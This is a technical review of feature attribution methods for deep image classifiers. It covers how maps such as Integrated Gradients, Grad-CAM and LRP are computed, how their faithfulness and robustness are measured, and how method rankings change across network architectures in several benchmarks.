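# Robustness and aggregation of feature attribution methods for deep image classifiers

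## Attribution maps and how they are tested

Feature attribution methods score each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a classifier's output. The scores from one method, for one image and one class, form an attribution map (often called a "saliency map"), which researchers usually display as a heatmap over the image. Engineers use the maps to debug networks and to look for shortcuts, such as recognising boats by the water around them. In medical imaging, developers use them to check whether a diagnosis came from the lesion or from something else in the scan.

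Dozens of attribution methods exist, and two methods often produce quite different maps for the same decision. The maps and the ranking of the methods also change when the network changes. One response is aggregation, which combines the maps of several methods for one prediction into a single map, most simply by averaging them. Checking whether the combined map is better requires a way to score maps, which has proved difficult because nobody knows what the correct map looks like for most images.

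### The classifier and its gradient

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and computes a number $f_c(x)$, called a logit, for each class $c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. A deep network computes the logits in many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter produces a feature map of where its pattern occurs. Most attribution experiments use networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

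Because every step is differentiable, software can compute the gradient $\partial f_c/\partial x$, which gives the rate at which the class score changes with each pixel. Many attribution methods start from this gradient.

### Ten methods that recur

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) collects the formulas for most gradient-based methods. Saliency is the plain gradient, usually as an absolute value, $|\partial f_c/\partial x|$, and its maps tend to look grainy. Input times Gradient multiplies the gradient by the pixel values, $x \odot \partial f_c/\partial x$, so a pixel with value zero scores zero whatever its gradient.

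Like ordinary backpropagation, Guided Backpropagation blocks the gradient at every ReLU whose input was negative, but it also sets negative gradients to zero. Its maps are crisp and show the outlines of objects.

Integrated Gradients compares the image with a baseline $\bar{x}$, often a black image, and adds up the gradients along the straight line between the two:

$$E_{IG}(x) = (x-\bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,d\alpha$$

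The scores sum to $f_c(x)-f_c(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. For a linear model $f(x)=w\cdot x$ with a black baseline, the formula gives pixel $i$ the score $w_i x_i$, the same as Input times Gradient.

SmoothGrad is a wrapper around another method, usually Saliency. It adds random noise to the image $N$ times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i E(x+g_i)$.

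Grad-CAM works on the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer instead of pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get a weight $\alpha_k$, then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k)$ and enlarges the result to image size. The feature maps often have only 7 by 7 or 14 by 14 cells, so the enlarged result is blurry.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score at the output and passes it down layer by layer. Each unit $j$ splits its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

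$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of input $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between units $i$ and $j$. Variants of LRP differ in how they treat negative contributions and denominators close to zero. DeepLIFT also works backwards through the layers, but it distributes the difference between the network's outputs on the input image and a reference image, according to the differences in activation.

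LIME and occlusion need no access to the weights. LIME cuts the image into superpixels, which are groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colour, then blanks out random subsets of them and records the output each time. It fits a linear model to those outputs and uses the coefficients as the superpixels' scores. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, often with grey, and scores the patch by the drop in the class output.

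These methods overlap. Adebayo and colleagues note from earlier work that a common variant of LRP and a common variant of DeepLIFT both reduce to Input times Gradient when a ReLU network has no bias terms and the baseline is zero. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that the same variant of DeepLIFT converges to Integrated Gradients when the steps between image and baseline are small. An average of five methods may therefore combine fewer than five independent measurements.

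Sarpong and Commey trace differences between methods to choices that users rarely see, including what it means for a feature to be absent, what the image is compared with, and which altered images count as its neighbours. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. If so, two methods can disagree without either containing a mistake. For example, Saliency measures the slope of the score at the image itself, while Integrated Gradients accounts for the whole path from a black image to that image.

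### Four meanings of "robust"

Researchers use the word "robust" for several properties of attribution. Input robustness is how little a map changes when the image changes slightly, for instance through camera noise. Cross-architecture stability is how closely maps, or the ranking of methods, stay the same when the network architecture changes. Some authors call a finding robust if different methods, such as Grad-CAM, LIME and Integrated Gradients, all mark the same region. Robustness can also mean resistance to deliberate attacks, in which an adversary looks for a change to the image that no viewer would notice but that substantially changes the map without changing the prediction. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) lists vulnerability to such attacks among the known weaknesses of attribution maps.

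A procedure can have any of these properties and still be useless. One that returned the same grey square for every image and network would be perfectly robust to input changes and perfectly stable across architectures, and no attacker could change its map. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, gives the same map of an image for every network, because it does not use the network. Robustness scores therefore mean little without a measure of faithfulness, which is how well a map matches what the network uses.

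### Deletion, insertion and a worked example

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to alter parts of the image and watch the output. In a deletion test the evaluator ranks the pixels or regions by their scores and removes them step by step from the top, putting black, a blur or an average colour in their place. If the map has found what the network uses, the probability of the class falls quickly. Zhang and McMillan write the score as an average over a set $Q$ of removal levels:

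$$\mathrm{Deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} p_c(x \text{ with its top fraction } q \text{ replaced})$$

Deletion tests often remove the most relevant regions first ("most relevant first"), and a lower class probability is then better. An evaluator can also remove the least relevant regions first, in which case the probability should stay high for as long as possible. Insertion starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. *READ* (2026), a study of attribution for video, omits the least-relevant-first test because it duplicates insertion. For a given ranking and replacement, restoring the top fraction of regions leaves the same ones visible as removing the rest. Most deletion tests record the probability of one class, but *Learn to Rank* (2026) removes regions from both ends of the ranking and records the classifier's accuracy over the whole evaluation set.

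Suppose a photograph of a dog has four regions: head, body, grass and sky. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.90. Map 1 ranks the regions head, body, grass, sky. Map 2 ranks them grass, head, body, sky. Removing regions from the top of each ranking gives these (invented) probabilities:

| Regions removed | Map 1 | Map 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Top one | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Top two | 0.10 | 0.35 |
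| Top three | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All four | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.44 |

Map 1 scores better because Map 2 ranks grass first, although the network barely uses it. The test can also be run by removing the least relevant regions first. For Map 1 the order is then sky, grass, body, head, and the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.89, 0.84, 0.55, 0.05, with a mean of 0.65. For Map 2 the order is sky, body, head, grass, and the probabilities might be 0.90, 0.89, 0.62, 0.07, 0.05, with a mean of 0.51. A higher mean is better in this version, so Map 1 again scores better. The two versions can disagree about which map is better, since a map can identify the most important region correctly and still rank the other regions wrongly.

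IROF (iterative removal of features) is a deletion test on superpixels. It ranks the superpixels by their average score, replaces them one by one with the image's mean colour, and divides each probability by the original one. The IROF score is the area above the resulting curve, so higher is better. In the example, dividing Map 1's column by 0.90 and averaging gives 0.34, which leaves an area of 0.66 above the curve. Map 2 gets 0.51. Deleting superpixels takes far fewer steps than deleting single pixels and avoids the speckled images that scattered deletions produce.

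### Infidelity and sensitivity

Deletion uses only the order of the scores. Infidelity also uses their size. It treats the map $\Phi(x)$ as a prediction of how much the output will change, draws random alterations $I$, and averages the squared error of that prediction:

$$\mathrm{Infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^\top \Phi(x) - \big(f_c(x) - f_c(x-I)\big)\right)^2\right]$$

Lower is better. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) credits infidelity measures to work by Yeh and colleagues from 2019.

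The dog example shows how Infidelity differs from deletion. Here the output is the probability, and each region is a feature that is 1 when present and 0 when removed. If Map 1 gives the head 0.50 and the body 0.30, the predicted drop from removing both is 0.80. The output does fall by 0.80, from 0.90 to 0.10, so the error is zero. Doubling every score in the map leaves the ranking and therefore the deletion result unchanged, but it raises the predicted drop to 1.60 and the squared error to 0.64. Rescaling a map can therefore change its Infidelity without changing the ranking of its regions. This matters for aggregation, which normalises the maps before combining them.

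Average-Sensitivity and Max-Sensitivity measure input robustness. For small random changes $r$ to the image, they are

$$\mathrm{Avg} = \mathbb{E}_r\,\lVert \Phi(x+r)-\Phi(x)\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{Max} = \max_{\lVert r\rVert\le\epsilon}\lVert \Phi(x+r)-\Phi(x)\rVert$$

and lower is better for both. Implementations often divide by the size of the original map, so that a method with large scores does not look unstable merely because of its units. Max-Sensitivity sounds like a test against attack, but software usually estimates the maximum by drawing a handful of random changes and keeping the worst. An attacker who follows the gradient will find worse ones. The grey square from above scores a perfect zero on both measures.

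### Missing ground truth and unnatural images

Unlike a classifier's predictions, attribution maps usually have no labels to be compared with, as Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Evaluators therefore rely on indirect properties such as stability and faithfulness. Human annotations cannot replace the missing labels. If a person outlines the dog and the map highlights the grass, the map may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the network is using the grass. A map that covers only the dog's ear may also be right, if the ear was enough for the network to make its prediction.

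Researchers can test attribution maps on artificial tasks where they know which part of the image a correct map should highlight. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, pasted pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one that came from a chosen group of classes. A correct map must highlight the espresso and ignore the baboon. Such tests show clearly whether a map is correct on the artificial task, but the result may not carry over to ordinary photographs.

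Deletion tests also produce images unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response may have little to do with the content that was removed. Suppose blacking out the sky in the dog picture lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 only because the network responded to the hard black rectangle itself. The test result would then wrongly indicate that the sky was important.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They ran the deletion test with several kinds of replacement and included a random ranking as a control. With black patches, the area under the confidence curve was nearly the same for the random ranking (0.355) and Grad-CAM (0.347). With attention masking, which removes a patch from the transformer's computation instead of painting over it, the area was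 0.512 for the random ranking and 0.336 for Grad-CAM. HiResCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, did slightly worse than random with black patches and clearly better than random with attention masking.

Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *Rethinking Saliency Maps*. They compared ten methods on four network designs and three datasets, and saw the same trends whether they replaced pixels with black, blur, noise or other values. Poolpol and colleagues, however, had set "black" to a value far outside the range of their test scans. When they used the lowest intensity in each scan instead, the gap between the random ranking (0.476) and Grad-CAM (0.323) reopened. In ordinary photographs, black pixels are common. The damage therefore probably comes more from implausible replacement values than from replacement itself, though the MRI study covers a single network with an accuracy of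 only 57%.

*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews the main remedies. ROAR ("remove and retrain") deletes the top-ranked pixels and retrains the network on the altered images, so that images with missing pixels are no longer unfamiliar inputs. But the retrained network is no longer the one whose decision the map was meant to explain. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, as a dog-shaped hole does. ROAD addresses this by filling the area with estimated pixel values, and it needs no retraining.

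Even with a perfect choice of replacement, an unfaithful map can score well. Zhang and McMillan exploited this deliberately with an optimiser that builds a map directly to maximise the insertion score. Its maps got the highest insertion scores on every network they tried, although they were fragmented and noisy, and the same optimisation could produce a prediction of the target class from an all-black image. To find out how, they switched off the internal channels that had supported the original prediction. On convolutional networks, about 80% of the insertion score remained, because the network was classifying the partly restored images correctly through other channels. A good insertion or deletion score is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a map to be faithful, particularly if the method was tuned on that score.

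### The parameter randomisation test

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check that needs no altered images. If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learned weights are replaced with random ones. They took Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, and randomised its weights in 17 steps, from the output layer to the first layer. At each step they recomputed the maps and measured their similarity to the originals. They repeated the test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing.

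Saliency and Grad-CAM passed the test, but Guided Backpropagation failed. Its maps stayed practically the same no matter how much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the method is unsuitable for tasks such as debugging, where the answer must depend on the model. This agrees with earlier theoretical work they cite, which found that Guided Backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

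Whether Integrated Gradients and Input times Gradient pass the randomization test depends on whether the evaluator first takes the absolute values of the scores. After several blocks of the network had been randomized, the outline of a bird was still visible and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the bird remains visible even when the gradient is random.

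Later work by Yona and Greenfeld accepted the principle of the test but argued that the choice of task confounds it. In a digit image the digit is the only object, so a trained network and a random one may both highlight it, and similar maps then can't be used to judge the method. When Yona and Greenfeld redesigned the tasks, including the espresso and the baboon, Guided Backpropagation and Saliency both passed. Guided Backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and it highlighted the right object.

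The most damaging criticism came from Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They began with an oddity. Guided Backpropagation and LRP do badly on the randomisation test, yet both clearly beat Saliency, Input times Gradient and Integrated Gradients on an occlusion test of faithfulness. Part of the explanation lies in the similarity measure, the structural similarity index, which contains the factor

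$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have zero covariance, so their similarity is close to the lowest possible, and a method that returned random noise would pass with top marks. Gradients in ReLU networks do look a lot like noise, which gives Saliency an advantage it has not earned.

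Binder and colleagues also showed that randomising only the upper layers preserves much of the network's computation. If the untouched lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the upper layers cannot make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. Some designs preserve even more, such as ResNets, whose skip connections let signals bypass a layer. Randomising a single layer of a ResNet can leave the class scores strongly correlated with the originals. A good method should then return a similar map, but the test would penalise it for doing so.

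Hedström and colleagues turned these complaints into two revised tests. Smooth MPRT (the initials stand for "model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, which removes much of the reward for noise. On VGG-16, an older convolutional network, the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34, and on ResNet-18 from about 0.50 to 0.46. Efficient MPRT drops the similarity measure. It compares the entropy $\xi$ of the map, a measure of its disorder, before and after all the weights are random:

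$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e})-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map for the randomised network. A faithful method should show a rise. No method was best on all four combinations of network and dataset.

Nobody disputes that Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed in the 2018 test on those networks and images, but the inference that the method is useless has become much weaker. The test can still identify a procedure that ignores the network, such as an edge detector, though it is a poor tool for ranking methods.

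### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists and then measured disagreement between attribution methods. In the interviews, 22 said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Few cared about the raw scores, which come in different units. To the data scientists, disagreement meant different top features, a different order among them, or opposite signs.

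The researchers turned those answers into six measures. These include feature agreement, which is the share of the top $k$ features that two methods have in common, and rank correlation, which compares how the methods order all the features. The image experiment used ResNet-18 and 1,449 photographs. LIME and KernelSHAP, a related method that also blanks out superpixels and fits a linear model, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

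That contrast partly reflects the units of comparison. An image has a few dozen superpixels but tens of thousands of pixels, and two maps can agree on which region matters while ranking the pixels inside it differently. LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Even so, a correlation of 0.001 is surprisingly low for two methods that both use the gradient of the same network.

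In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues asked people how they settle such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, half used a personal rule of thumb, such as a favourite algorithm, and about a third had no way of deciding. Only two proposed measuring faithfulness. The sample is tiny, but the answers help explain the appeal of aggregation, which does not require the user to choose a method.

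### Depth, complexity and the network families

Depth is the number of layers with learned weights between the image and the output. Complexity has no agreed definition. Authors use the word for the number of weights, the amount of computation, the pattern of connections between layers or, loosely, how intricate a function the network has learned. The network families used in attribution experiments differ in all of these respects. The table gives one typical member of each family, with its approximate number of weights.

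| Network | Year | Layers | Weights | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2014 | 16 | 138 million | Plain chain, each layer feeding the next |
| Inception v3 | 2015 | 48 | 24 million | Parallel branches with filters of different sizes, joined at the end of each block |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 50 | 26 million | Skip connections that add a block's input to its output |
| DenseNet-121 | 2016 | 121 | 8 million | Each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block |
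| MobileNet v2 | 2018 | 53 | 3.5 million | Lightweight filters that treat each channel separately, with skip connections |
| ViT-B/16 | 2020 | 12 blocks | 86 million | Attention between image patches, with skip connections |

Most model families come in several sizes. ResNets, for instance, range from 18 to 152 layers with the same basic design, which makes them the best family for studying the effect of depth alone. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and uses attention to exchange information between all the patches. It has no stack of convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM has to be adapted to work on it. Each of its 12 blocks contains several weight layers, so the number of blocks is not directly comparable to the number of layers in a VGG.

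Whether a deeper network is more complex also depends on how complexity is defined. DenseNet-121 has more than seven times as many layers as VGG-16 but about a seventeenth of the weights. Skip connections make even the layer count ambiguous, because much of the signal in a ResNet passes through fewer layers than the nominal depth.

Krishna and colleagues suggested that disagreement between methods may grow with the complexity of the model, reasoning that a complicated function is harder to summarise and can be summarised wrongly in more ways. Their evidence came from tabular data on criminal defendants and loan applicants, where disagreement for a neural network with four hidden layers was similar to or stronger than disagreement for logistic regression, a simple linear model. On images they tested only ResNet-18, so they could not compare networks of different depths.

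## How the ranking of methods changes between networks

If one method were the most faithful on every network, users could simply choose it, and disagreement between methods would matter less. Since 2024, researchers have tested this with several benchmarks that score many methods on many networks. The results differ, partly because the benchmarks measure faithfulness in different ways.

### Meta-Rank

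*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Meta-Rank, a benchmark that covers eight methods: Saliency, Input times Gradient, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP, Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and Guided Grad-CAM. Deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backpropagation, blocks negative signals in the backward pass but ignores which ReLUs were active in the forward pass. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine outlines to Grad-CAM's blurry regions.

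The six networks are all convolutional: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-b2 and DenseNet-121. The four datasets contain satellite photographs (NWPU-RESISC45), pictures of dishes (Food-101), scenes such as beaches and offices (Places-365), and ImageNet photographs. Duan and colleagues tested 13 of the 24 possible pairs of network and dataset, each with both deletion orders (most relevant first and least relevant first), which makes 26 test cases. In each case they deleted pixels step by step, recorded the network's accuracy, and ranked the eight methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

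To combine the 26 rankings, they counted how often each method beat each of the others. If method $p$ ranks above method $q$ in a share $P_{pq}$ of the test cases, their overall scores $\kappa$ should satisfy

$$\kappa_p-\kappa_q=\log\frac{P_{pq}}{1-P_{pq}}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of a win. A method that wins 20 of 26 cases against another method has log-odds of $\log(20/6)\approx 1.2$, and one that wins 13 has log-odds of zero. Eight methods form 28 pairs, so the eight scores have to fit 28 equations at once.

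| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Input times Gradient | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Saliency | −0.05 |
| LRP | −0.22 |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Input times Gradient's lead over Integrated Gradients corresponds to winning about 15 of 26 cases, which is little better than chance. The top three methods are also closely related. The gap between first and last place corresponds to odds of about 540 to 1, which 26 cases are too few to establish. Deconvolution's last place is therefore better supported than the size of its score. The ranking also depends on the mix of cases, of which ten use satellite photographs and only six use ImageNet.

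### How far the 26 rankings differ

Duan and colleagues compared rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. They used three networks (ResNet-18, Inception-v4 and VGG-19) and three datasets (all except Places-365). They called correlations above 0.8 strong, those between 0.6 and 0.8 moderate, and lower ones weak.

| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
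|---|---|---|
| Only the network | 18 | 2 |
| Only the dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Only the deletion order | 9 | 0 |

The rankings of methods correlate strongly between networks in only two cases, both for ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101, one for each deletion order. On ImageNet with the most relevant pixels deleted first, LRP was the worst method on Inception-v4 but did much better on ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Changing the dataset could matter just as much. On VGG-19, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on Food-101.

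A correlation of 0.8 is a demanding threshold with only eight methods. If one method falls from first place to fifth and the four below it each move up by one, the correlation drops to 0.76, although most pairs of methods are still in the same order. The counts are a good reason to check a ranking on a new network before relying on it there, but they do not show that the rankings are unrelated.

Random measurement error could also produce low correlations. Duan and colleagues checked this by comparing the rankings from four checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a ResNet-18 trained on satellite photographs. The ranking at epoch 200 differed by only one change from the rankings at epochs 100 and 150, in both deletion orders. Further tests with Inception-v4 and Food-101 supported the result. The measurement is therefore repeatable, and the differences between networks are unlikely to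 be noise. However, late checkpoints of one training run are nearly the same network, so the comparison does not show whether two ResNet-18s trained from different random starting weights would give the same ranking.

ROAD is a deletion test that fills the removed area with estimated pixel values. Its developers had reported that it brings the two deletion orders into agreement. Duan and colleagues ran it in both orders on ResNet-18 with satellite photographs and on Inception-v4 with food images, and found no strong correlation between any of the four resulting rankings of methods. The supplement to *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* reports that, on Inception-v4, LRP was the best method when the most relevant pixels were removed first and the worst when the least relevant were removed first. For Integrated Gradients, Input times Gradient and DeepLIFT, accuracy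 often fell faster when the supposedly least relevant pixels were removed first, so reversing the order in which these methods ranked the pixels would have given better scores.

This small test can't isolate the effect of the network because four of its six comparisons change both the network and the dataset. It does show that filling in removed pixels more effectively is not enough to make rankings agree.

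Meta-Rank uses plain deletion, so it has all the problems of unnatural images. Duan and colleagues expect the resulting bias to cancel out over a diverse set of test cases, but this works only if the bias differs from case to case. If blanking pixels favours the same kind of map on every network, all 26 rankings share the error and averaging does not remove it.

### Deleting one patch from a network that expects it

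Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, dealt with unnatural images by adapting the network to them. They divide each image into 16 patches, blank out one random patch in half of the training images, and fine-tune the network on the result. At test time they blank out each patch in turn and record how far the class logit falls. They also add up the map's pixel scores within each patch. The in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops, averaged over the ImageNet validation images:

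$$\mathrm{IDSDS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} r\Big(\big\langle \textstyle\sum_{i\in p_m}\Phi_i(x_n)\big\rangle_m,\ \big\langle f_c(x_n)-f_c(x_n^{p_m})\big\rangle_m\Big)$$

Here $x_n^{p_m}$ is image $n$ without patch $p_m$, and $r$ is the rank correlation over the patches. A map that puts every patch in the right order scores 1.

The patch is chosen at random, so the class can't be inferred from the position of the hole. The same fine-tuned network can also be used for every method, whereas ROAR requires training a new network for each. Only the order of the drops counts, so a more confident network has no advantage, and networks can be compared.

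A drawback is that the map explains a slightly different network from the original. The change seems small. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9%, and the probability of the target class moved by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. Accuracy with the most damaging patch missing rose from 41.9% to 54.0%, a sign that the network had become used to blank patches. The test also does not measure whether a map is right within a patch, or what happens when several patches are missing together.

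Hesse and colleagues evaluated 23 methods, counting variants and two networks with built-in explanations. They also scored 19 of them with an ordinary incremental deletion test on a ResNet-50 without the fine-tuning. A selection of the results, where higher is better in both columns:

| Method | IDSDS | Incremental deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, random baseline | 0.255 | 0.198 |
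| The same, absolute values | 0.125 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.537 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.111 | 0.264 |
| Saliency | 0.127 | 0.196 |
| Input times Gradient | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| The same, absolute values | 0.103 | 0.242 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.224 |

Even the best general-purpose method scores far below 1. BagNet-33, a network that classifies an image by adding up evidence from small patches, reached 0.797, but its attribution map comes almost directly from its computation and is not available for other networks.

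Earlier studies found that absolute values make better maps than signed ones, and the incremental test gives the same result. On the IDSDS, however, taking the absolute value roughly halves the score of Integrated Gradients, though it helps weaker methods such as Input times Gradient. The drop occurs because an absolute map treats evidence against a class like evidence for it. In the dog photograph, for example, removing a patch of water that counts against "dog" raises the network's score for "dog", and a signed map can rank that patch last.

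To find out why the incremental test gives the opposite result, Hesse and colleagues recomputed the attribution map after every deletion step instead of using the intact image's map throughout. Signed Integrated Gradients and signed Input times Gradient then did best. They tentatively suggest that signs describe small changes to the image well, while the size of the scores matters more once most of the image is gone.

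### Network design and attribution quality

The same score allowed Hesse and colleagues to vary one design choice at a time and see whether most methods improved:

| Design choice | Effect on the IDSDS of most methods |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16 | Highest on VGG-16, lowest on ViT-B/16 |
| More layers (ResNet-18, 50, 101, 152) | Lower |
| Wider layers (Wide ResNet-50) | Lower |
| No batch normalisation | Higher |
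| No bias terms either | Higher still |
| Map computed for the probability instead of the logit | Lower |

Batch normalisation rescales the signals inside a network during training to keep them in a steady range. Removing it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points before fine-tuning, while removing the bias terms as well lowered it by 2.6 points in total. The results for depth, normalisation, bias and softmax also held for VGG networks. Across all the networks, higher accuracy tended to go with a lower IDSDS, and for the same gain in accuracy, extra depth reduced attribution quality more than extra width did.

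A deep network could have a low IDSDS even if its attribution maps are good, because it may depend less on any one patch, which would make the 16 drops smaller and harder to rank. The published accuracies are consistent with this explanation, since removing the most damaging patch lowers accuracy by about 27 percentage points for the fine-tuned ResNet-18 and about 21 for ResNet-152. But BagNet-33 loses only 13 points and has by far the highest IDSDS, so low dependence on single patches is not enough to produce a low score. IDSDS falls consistently with depth in two network families, but the cause is uncertain.

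The ranking of methods can stay the same even when every method scores lower. Hesse and colleagues describe the ranking as "fairly stable" over VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, although the top method changed. Grad-CAM and the closely related XGrad-CAM tended to rank first on the networks with high scores, and Integrated Gradients with a random baseline on those with low scores. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the last layer of a simple network may contain enough information for a correct map, while a more complicated network requires a method that takes every layer into account.

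### Twenty metrics on the same maps

Unlike Meta-Rank, *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) varied the metric most. Its benchmark, LATEC, applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to photographs, medical volumes and 3D point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. This gives 7,560 valid combinations, which exclude, for example, attention-based methods on convolutional networks. For images, the networks are ResNet-50, EfficientNet-b0 and DeiT, a vision transformer. Eleven metrics measure faithfulness, six robustness to small changes, and three how concentrated a map is.

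Metrics meant to measure the same property often disagreed. For Occlusion, Input times Gradient, DeepLIFT and Score-CAM (a relative of Grad-CAM), only about 27% of image settings showed significantly better agreement between metrics than random rankings would. Agreement was much better for three other methods, including Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines.

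The results for Occlusion show where such disagreement comes from. On images, it ranked third of 17 under region perturbation, which deletes whole patches, and sixteenth under pixel flipping, which deletes pixels in small groups. Occlusion computes its scores by covering patches, so region perturbation closely matches how it works, while pixel flipping requires a finer ordering of pixels than it computes. More generally, metrics with similar mechanics gave similar rankings, as pixel flipping, insertion and deletion did. ROAD, which was designed to correct the faults of these three metrics, was negatively correlated with them.

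On medical volumes, a method's rank varied across the faithfulness metrics by a similar amount on all three networks, with a standard deviation of 3.1 to 3.6 places. Random ranks would give a standard deviation of about 4 places on the convolutional networks and 5 on the transformer.

Metric settings are a further source of variation. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) point out in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that nobody can determine the right settings without ground truth, and that evaluators can exploit this freedom.

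Klein and colleagues concluded that rankings "typically generalize well" between networks, including from convolutional networks to transformers. Expected Gradients ranked first for faithfulness on images in both groups. They named the Grad-CAM family and LRP as exceptions. The Grad-CAM family's rankings changed a lot. Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each location separately, ranked fourth of 14 methods on convolutional networks and fourteenth of 17 on the transformer. LRP's ranking also changed, but the comparison is not entirely fair because the transformer required different propagation rules.

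### Newer transformers

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers or transformer hybrids, mostly newer designs than ViT-B/16. It uses 1,000 ImageNet photographs that come with outlines of the objects. One of its tests, the pointing game, checks whether the attribution map's highest point lies inside a box around the object. Across pairs of networks, the rankings of the methods had an average correlation of 0.35 (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

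Some of the largest changes involve Grad-CAM. Its peak fell inside the box on 98% of images with ResNet-50 and 93% with ViT-B/16, but only 55% with EfficientViT-B2, where a random point would have done so on about 60%. EfficientViT uses linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention but still lets every location draw on the whole image. Its final feature maps were much flatter than those of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Nishankar and colleagues infer that when the maps are this flat, Grad-CAM produces a peak in the wrong place.

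The ranking for input robustness changed just as abruptly. Grad-CAM++ had a Max-Sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50, 0.21 on Swin and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. Its weights contain a fraction whose denominator can come close to zero when all patches attend to one another. The average of 17.2 exaggerates the problem. In a separate run on 100 images, the highest score was 523 but the median was 2.0, which is still about ten times the score on ResNet-50.

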